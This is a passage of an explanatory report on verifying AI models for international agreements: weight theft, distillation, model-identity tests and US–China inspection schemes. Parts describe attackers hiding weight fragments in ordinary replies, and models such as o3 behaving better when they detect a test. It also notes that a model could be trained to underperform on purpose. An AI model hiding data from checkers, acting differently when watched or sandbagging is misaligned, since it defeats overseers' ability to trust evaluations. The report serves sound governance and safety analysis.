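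Summaries are far smaller than the raw activations. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors using up to 3,000 transcripts. On a model of this size, saving one layer's activations for a single token from each transcript would produce 98 MB, which would take ten days to download. If the researcher trained the detector on the server instead, its score would take up a few bytes, and a simple detector with one number per activation would take up 33 KB. An output limit therefore favours researchers who can say in advance what they want to calculate over those who need to look through the raw numbers to find a research question.

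Some valuable secrets are small enough to get through any size limit. Brown and colleagues cite work that recovered a model's exact final layer using only its API. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that several major providers removed or restricted an API feature after researchers used it to reconstruct the full set of scores behind a model's choice of words. So the operator also has to control which results leave, even small ones.

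A commercial service can't operate under a 10 MB limit, because it has to send replies to its customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over one of the developer's servers and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. If 1,000 GB of replies leave each day, the attacker could copy out a 1 TB model in about a day.

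Their defence uses separate machines to check the replies. A model picks its words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed that the checker can reuse. The checker flags words that the real model would have been very unlikely to pick with that seed. In tests on an open model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data, which would lengthen the theft to more than 200 days.

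Compression would undo much of that gain, since stealing the file at 1.15 bits per weight would take only 29 days. Brown and colleagues model the thief's chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days. If p were 1%, a 200-day theft would succeed 13% of the time, while a 29-day theft would succeed 75% of the time. The checker also gives no protection if the interface is meant to hand out internals, since a user who downloads weights that way hasn't tampered with anything.

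### Copying abilities without copying weights

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without getting any of its weights. It can do this through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but many forbid outsiders to do so.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit might not have stopped the collection.

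The dispute then spread to governments. In September, the United States accused Chinese firms of "aggressively" copying its leading models (Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*). China threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Martindale adds that developers may be able to stop direct attacks fairly simply, but can do much less about rivals who buy conversations from third parties.

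In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that they described increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). Later that month, sources said the American crackdown on distillation, along with chip restrictions, threatened Chinese AI development (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)).

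It is hard to say how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and Brown and colleagues note that models copied through queries usually perform significantly worse than the originals.

Outside evaluators are a minor route for this kind of copying, since anyone with a commercial account can collect answers. If Claude's answers averaged 4 KB, 16 million of them would total 64 GB and take more than 17 years to pass through a limit of 10 MB a day. Evaluators could still leak material that customers don't get, such as raw reasoning or answers from an unreleased model, and a rival might value even a few of these highly.

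Very short answers can also transfer some ability from one model to another. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues let Claude Haiku, a small model, ask the stronger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about problems that Haiku had got wrong. Opus could see the correct solutions. Haiku then corrected between 7% and 72% of its wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, but most of the improvement came from checking its own work. On programming problems, it corrected 37.9% with Opus's help and 36.4% when it answered its own questions. The experiment suggests that a strict limit on output would slow the copying of abilities as well as the theft of weights.

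### Telling which model is answering

Some sellers supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses where customers can reach a model) run by unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. These were resellers rather than developers supplying a model to a government, but an outsider who can only send questions has the same difficulty confirming which model is answering in either case.

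Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and calculates

D = (match rate within the trusted answers) + (match rate within the service's answers) − 2 × (match rate between the two sets).

Suppose the tester asks each model to flip a coin. The real model answers "heads" 70% of the time, and a substitute does so 50% of the time. Two answers from the real model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the substitute match with probability 0.50, and so do one answer from each model. So D = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the service were running the real model, all three match rates would be 0.58 and D would be zero, apart from chance variation. For longer answers, the test counts how many words or characters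 match in the same position.

Gao and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of 5% and collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. With compressed or watermarked models, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of attempts. It detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four. They also tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released.

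A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting only some of the answers. If the coin-flipping service used the substitute a fifth of the time, it would return "heads" 66% of the time. D would fall from 0.08 to 0.0032, a twenty-fifth of its earlier value, because it scales with the square of the share replaced. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of a large model's answers came from a compressed version, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

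Classifiers trained to tell original models' writing from that of compressed versions were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself was no more reliable, because a provider can instruct it to give another name.

TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) handles partial substitution better. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the answers that still look very unlikely. On 26 honest endpoints, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. With 200 requests, it caught a provider replacing 10% of the answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But it never caught the substitution in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. This is the sort of swap a developer could make most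 easily.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a substitute model is harder to detect when it takes over an existing conversation, because it starts to imitate the style of the model before it. A classifier recognised DeepSeek's model as an impostor 97% of the time in its own conversations, but only 72% of the time when it had taken over from Claude Sonnet. For the cheaper Claude Haiku, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. Special test questions, such as asking for a random number, still exposed the substitutes, but they also wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations. A simple program could recognise 98% of most kinds of test question, so a dishonest provider could send only those to the real model.

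Tian's solution is to use an ordinary conversation and ask the official model for several replies at the same point. The tester then ranks the suspect reply among them by how typical it is of the claimed model. With four official replies, a reply from an honest service has a one-in-five chance of ranking last, so the tester must combine results from several turns. After four turns, the method caught 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest services.

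All of these methods need a trusted reference. API-TAIL requires the claimed model's weights, and Tian's method requires the developer's official service. These methods can catch a cheating reseller, but a government testing an unreleased closed model has nothing independent to compare it with. If the developer supplies both the model and the reference, the two will match even if both come from the wrong model.

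An evaluator could at least check whether the public later gets the same model, because Gao and colleagues' method can compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. The evaluator would save answers from the pre-release test and repeat the prompts after release. The method can detect a small amount of further training, so it would probably flag harmless updates too, and it would not show whether a change made the model more dangerous. New safeguards would also affect the answers, so the comparison works best if the evaluator can test both versions with the safeguards off.

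Deeper access helps, but the checker still needs a trusted copy of the weights for comparison. Some methods compare a summary of the model's activations with those from the trusted copy. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text it liked, run it through the real model afterwards and submit the resulting activations. *DiFR* (2025) guards against this by also checking the model's random choices against a shared seed, and it can detect heavy compression within 300 tokens.

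Mathematical proofs could in principle show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer. In late 2025, such a proof took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. At 1,000 seconds per token, proving a 100-token reply would take more than a day. Attestation in secure hardware is much faster, and Cai and colleagues consider it the most robust option.

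### When the model recognises the test

Even perfect proof of a model's identity would not show how it behaves outside the test. A model can behave well when it detects a test and worse when it doesn't. A hash or statistical comparison of weights would not catch this, because the weights are the same in both cases.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it detects a test, and it detects nine tests out of ten. The testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of their tests. Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about 1% rather than 10%.

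Real models show signs of this problem. OpenAI's o3 misbehaved covertly almost twice as often when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested. If the higher rate is closer to its behaviour in ordinary use, the normal test understated o3's rate of covert misbehaviour by 45%.

Secure testing may make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested, because an isolated machine, unfamiliar tools and a long series of questions about weapons are all clues. AISI removed some of these clues by imitating a real programming assistant, but models could still spot the sabotage scenarios. Tests that resemble ordinary work also make it harder for a dishonest developer to pick out the evaluator's questions and treat them differently.

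With white-box access, a researcher can also look for activations that signal awareness of a test, suppress them and see whether the model's behaviour changes. NDIF's users can already do this with open models, but usually only the developer's staff can do it with closed ones. The results need careful interpretation, since suppressing those activations may also affect other parts of the model's reasoning.

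### The cases compared

Unless the weights are open, outsiders rely at least partly on the company to know what they are studying, although European inspectors could check the company's servers.

| Case | Who holds the weights | What the outsider can do | What can leak | How the outsider checks identity | What punishes a breach | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | The service; anyone can download a copy | Read and change internals | No secret weights | Repeat an experiment on a downloaded copy | Loss of the service | NDIF, but nobody can recall the weights |
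| Christchurch Call pilot | No weights involved; LinkedIn and Dailymotion held the data | Run approved programs on hidden records | Facts about users, limited by review and, at LinkedIn, added noise | No check that the records were genuine | Refusal of further requests | Each company |
| Secure-hardware test of Gemini | Google | Ask secret questions and read the answers | Answers; the questions, if Google cheated | Attestation, partly through Google's own services | Contract and reputation | Google |
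| METR's tests for OpenAI | OpenAI | Query versions with fewer safeguards and read raw reasoning | Reasoning, training details, METR's questions | OpenAI's word | Lawsuits and loss of future access | OpenAI |
| US tests of American models | The developer | Test before release, often with reduced safeguards | Dangerous answers, early knowledge of abilities | No published method | Mainly loss of cooperation | The developer |
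| US tests of Chinese open models | The US testing centre has its own copy | Run any test | No secret weights | Compare files and repeat published tests | No access agreement to breach | Nobody |
| AISI's tests of American models | The developer | Test with safeguards off and attack the safeguards | Dangerous answers, details of safeguards | No published method | Mainly loss of cooperation | The developer or the US government |
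| EU testing under Article 92 (not yet used) | The developer | Demand any access its staff have, including to weights | Potentially the weights themselves | Inspect the servers | Fines or a market ban if the developer obstructs | The developer by leaving the market; the US government by forbidding access |

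## Whether any of these arrangements could work between rival governments

Suppose the United States and China agree not to deploy any AI model above a stated danger level. They choose a set of tasks related to making biological weapons and attacking power grids. If a model completes more than 20% of the tasks, its developer may not release it or offer it to customers. Neither government trusts the scores the other reports, so each wants to test the other's models.

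Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so American officials can already test them after release. The leading American models are closed, more capable, and not on sale in China. China would therefore learn more from mutual testing, and the United States would risk exposing more secrets.

### Each kind of access in turn

Downloading the weights works well for models that are already public. It can't enforce this agreement, however, because publishing a model deploys it, and nobody can recall the copies. To allow testing before release, each developer would have to give its weights to a rival government.

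The two governments could instead let each other's testers send questions to models on the developers' servers, as AISI's testers do. The Chinese testers would see only the models the Americans chose to show them. A developer could keep a stronger model for the military and never mention it, or put a weaker one behind the interface.

The test questions would also reveal sensitive information. To find out whether a model could attack China's power grid, the testers would need to ask realistic questions about how the grid works, and these would show American officials which parts China considers vulnerable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, make a similar point about joint research on AI's threat to a country's digital infrastructure. The testers could ask about an imaginary grid instead, but they would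 learn less about the threat to the real one.

Testers could also be spies. They would need a version of the model with reduced safeguards, so during the test a rival's experts could use a capable hacking or weapons assistant. The agreement exists to control the models closest to the limit, which are also the ones a government would least want to show a rival. Bucknall and colleagues add that testers' techniques for getting a model's best performance could help a rival improve its own models. A precise test of a dangerous ability could even guide a state trying to build a model with that ability.

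Remote execution with manual approval, as in the Christchurch Call pilot, would protect the weights better. But it would also reveal more about what the inspecting government wants to learn, because officials from the government holding the weights would read each program before running it.

A secure enclave could hide both the questions and the weights, but the tests so far have used American chips. China and the United States would each be wary of the other's chips, and neither would want the server in the other's building.

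No court could be counted on to enforce these arrangements between rival governments. If Chinese testers passed an American model's answers to their army, the International Court of Justice could hear the case only if both governments agreed, and the developer's contract would give it little protection. China also couldn't threaten to close its market, as the European Union does, because the American companies don't sell their leading models there.

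That leaves political reprisals, such as export restrictions. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). These measures hurt, but both governments already use them in other disputes. A government might therefore keep quiet about a violation in exchange for lower tariffs, or falsely accuse its rival to justify restrictions it already wanted.

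Finally, whoever runs the servers can end the tests, and is most likely to do so in a crisis, when the other side most needs the results. New START, a nuclear arms treaty, let the United States and Russia each carry out 18 inspections a year. The two countries paused inspections during the Covid pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. Even Britain, a close ally, lost access to new American models for 17 days in 2026.

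### Finding models that nobody has declared

Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on concealment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a rule much like the one in the scenario and divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a country's declarations about its computing are accurate, including the test results of its declared models. They must also check that the country has no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

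Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle detect violations without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of what they run, for confidential analysis | Needs more research; insecure chips may need replacing | The supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | Needs more research; the strongest versions need new hardware | Difficult to build, install and secure |
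| Sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Needs more research and separate trusted computers | A country may disguise its code or data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and for a reward | Could start with little preparation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Could start with little preparation | Staff may lie convincingly |
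| Intelligence work | Each country spies on the other | Already common | Hard to prove a violation to anyone else |

Each layer is meant to catch what the others miss. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 30% chance of exposing a hidden model. Six independent layers would expose it 88% of the time, and the last three alone, which need the least preparation, would do so 66% of the time. But those three all depend heavily on people, so a government could weaken them together by limiting the project to a few loyal staff. If the three always failed together, their combined chance of exposing the model would be only 30%.

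Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until research and infrastructure progress substantially, but they don't estimate how many years this would take. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion while assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that militaries will insist on secrecy.

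Harack and colleagues' scheme would put special hardware in data centres to check what the chips are doing. The two countries would also set up a separate data centre whose equipment both had verified. In the scenario, China would send a model's weights to this shared centre, the United States would send its questions, and both would receive the score. The hardware in China's ordinary data centres would then check that the deployed model was the one that had passed.

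The shared centre would let governments trust a rival's chips only if experts could find hidden flaws in them. One idea is to scan a chip's physical layout and compare it with the published design. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, five of which don't need the suspected country's permission. Analysts can use satellites to look for the heat from large data centres, and they can follow electricity use, customs records, large payments and reports from whistleblowers. A country could try to hide a data centre by building it underground and pumping the heat into a lake, or by putting it next to a power station so that its electricity use attracts less attention.

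Three further methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which all need the host country's consent. The other two use chips that report their location or any forbidden use. Both would require an agreement with chip makers and wouldn't cover the many chips already in use.

Most of the methods Wasil and colleagues describe would reveal where a country could be training a model, but not how dangerous the model was. They leave the verification of agreed safety tests to future research.

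Another difficulty is that Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, such as training a leading model or serving millions of customers. Once a model exists, a small team can run it on one or two servers. Verification might therefore catch a country that offered a forbidden model to the public but miss one that gave it to a few dozen military hackers.

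### What an inspected country may hide

Chemical weapons inspectors face a similar conflict between secrecy and proof. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country. The treaty's organisation, the OPCW, sends the inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice inspections of data centres, based on challenge inspections.

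Under the treaty's rules on managed access, the inspected country can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays;
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data;
- limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present;
- have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random;
- in exceptional cases, let only particular inspectors into a room.

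In return for being allowed to hide things, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show that they are unrelated to the alleged violation. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

An American data centre could use much the same rules with inspectors acting for China. The operator could turn off the screens and refuse to show the weights or the model's design. It could instead offer power readings and a test that shows only whether the model is over the limit. Such a test would be like checking a sample for a nerve agent without analysing everything else in it.

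Random selection would also work well in some cases. If 50 of a data centre's 1,000 racks were running a forbidden model and inspectors chose 60 at random, they would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one rack was running it, the chance would be 6%. As with the other methods, a large commercial service would be much easier to find than a single copy.

The treaty's timetable would be far too slow for software. Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival, and the host can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Chemicals can leave traces that survive a five-day delay, but an operator transferring data at 1 GB per second could move 1 TB of weights elsewhere in 17 minutes and then erase the original. An AI agreement would therefore need equipment that records activity continuously, with seals that show whether anyone has tampered with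 it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives little evidence of how managed access would work after a serious accusation, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The OPCW has done better with declared stockpiles, and by July 2023 it had confirmed that all of them were destroyed. But Syria declared a stockpile in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force used sarin and chlorine after that. The AI agreement would have the same weakness if it relied mainly on countries' declarations.

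American law also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Congress would probably want at least as much protection for data centres. China would then ask for the same exceptions, and each government could refuse the inspections the other most wanted.

Other safeguards also have problems. A neutral host that held both countries' weights in escrow could stop either side from ending the tests on its own, but it would be a very attractive target for spies. In 2010 Britain opened a centre to inspect source code from the Chinese company Huawei, but by 2018 the centre's oversight board could give only limited assurance about the security risks. Cryptographic proofs wouldn't require trusting anyone's chips, but they are still far too slow for the largest models.

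### What contact exists

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since at least 2023 but have not announced any plan to test each other's models. Bucknall and colleagues record a formal dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their governments used different names for the subject. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government announcing an "AI Dialogue".

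US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not mention such an exchange. Even if it happened, each government could still test only its own country's unreleased models.

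The incident channel was also vague. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Later that month, the leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement would be even harder to check than the rule in the scenario. Harack and colleagues think that even after five years of work, countries could verify detailed rules on AI weapons only to a limited degree.

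China spreads AI testing across several organisations. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, and officials check political content as well as other risks. Several leading Chinese developers have also signed safety commitments released by a think tank under the country's industry ministry, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

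China was not a founding member of the international network of safety institutes, and no Chinese institute took part in the joint tests the network had published by July 2025. Chinese and American scientists have had more contact. They write AI papers together more often than scientists from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and both countries contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety.

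There is no public record of a Chinese body testing an unreleased American model, or an American body testing an unreleased Chinese one. The blogger tomsmilton writes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that AISI was the only non-American government organisation to receive Mythos for safety testing. This leaves out the EU's cybersecurity agency, which later began testing a released version, but it is consistent with China having had no access.

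### Where rivals could work together more safely

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of cooperation by asking whether each would advance dangerous abilities, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to cause harm. They consider verification research and shared protocols safer than joint infrastructure or joint evaluations.

American and Chinese engineers could design a network tap together without revealing anything about either country's models, but one side might hide a flaw in the design that let it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such equipment openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. The engineers would also have to avoid revealing too much about the data centres where they planned to install the tap.

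Protocols could include a shared definition of an AI incident, which would help with the new channel, or rules on when a model is too dangerous to release. Such protocols mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form. Governments sometimes use standards to favour their own companies, but this is less dangerous than giving a rival's testers an unprotected model.

Joint evaluations are riskier because the testers may need privileged access to the models and to each other's systems. They would be safer if they covered subjects such as false or biased answers instead of weapons and hacking. The two countries could also begin with GLM-5.2 or another open-weight model. Each could run the same public questions on its own copy and compare the results, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Llama. This would carry almost no risk and would show whether the two countries could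 agree on a score before a treaty depended on it.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to get wider agreement on outside checks during its presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for a global AI deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four safeguards, one of which would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks of their models.

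The Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked AI companies to be open with it. The announcement doesn't say who would choose the experts, how much access they would get or what would happen if a developer refused.

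An independent expert who checks a company isn't necessarily independent of that company's government. An audit of OpenAI by AVERI or of DeepSeek by a Chinese university could satisfy the principle, but neither would reassure the other country. The Compact would help in the scenario only if it let foreign experts take part.

AISI has the skills to be one of those experts. But its access to American models depends on Washington's goodwill, and it works closely with the American testing centre, so China has reason to doubt its neutrality. Politico reported that American reservations and Chinese ambitions are both obstacles to an agreement, according to Enikos' Greek account, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026).

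### The sceptical case

A sceptic would first argue that secretly using a forbidden model for hacking or military research might give a country a decisive advantage over one that kept the agreement. The country could cheat using a few servers, and the methods most likely to catch it aren't ready.

At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, models' hacking abilities would double 12 times before a five-year verification programme finished. The tasks that defined the danger level might be trivial for models by then, and the verification equipment might be checking for the wrong thing.

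The tests could also give misleading results. A developer might train a model to do badly on purpose, or divide a dangerous task between several models that each passed. Harack and colleagues list both among the open problems in evaluation. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that a country can prove it has followed a technical rule that doesn't make anyone safer.

Verification could also be abused. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that careless verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. A network of devices able to monitor every large data centre would be useful to a government that wanted to watch its own citizens, or to hackers who got control of it.

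The politics are unpromising too. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Agreements between rivals also don't necessarily last. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with approved cameras, as an example of how rivals can share limited information, but the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

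### The hopeful case

Optimists reply that rivals have made such agreements when frightened enough. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty for years, partly because of doubts about verification. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites to measure explosions. Bucknall and colleagues credit this joint experiment with helping arms control. The treaty, which limited something each country wanted to keep secret, came into force in 1990.

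Both governments could benefit from a limit on AI even if they remained hostile, since terrorists could use an American or a Chinese model against either country. Baker and colleagues think a near-miss or a terrorist attack involving AI might persuade governments to cooperate quickly. If so, the governments would need verification methods that already worked.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more access, including physical inspections of data centres, can often take the place of missing technology. Large data centres are hard to hide, and only a few factories can make advanced chips. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring countries or companies to expose their secrets. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (amodo) argues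 that such tools would let the US and China slow AI development without naively trusting each other.

An agreement can also deter cheating without a court, because a side that catches the other cheating can stop complying. Suppose China values American restraint at 100 and would gain 40 by secretly deploying a forbidden model. If being caught would end American restraint, China's expected loss from cheating is 100 times the chance of being caught, so it should comply as long as that chance is above 40%. With the invented figures used earlier, the three layers based on people would have a 66% chance of catching cheating if they worked independently, which is enough to deter it, but only a 30% chance if they failed together, which is too low.

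This argument answers the complaint about courts well, but it holds only if the agreement's benefits are large compared with the gain from cheating. It fails if one secret deployment would bring a lasting military advantage. It also depends on a real chance of detection, which neither government could count on today for a model running on a few servers. For now, the sceptics are right about the ban in the scenario, although a narrower agreement covering only models offered to the public would be much easier to check. The two governments could start building and testing the equipment for it before agreeing on any limit.
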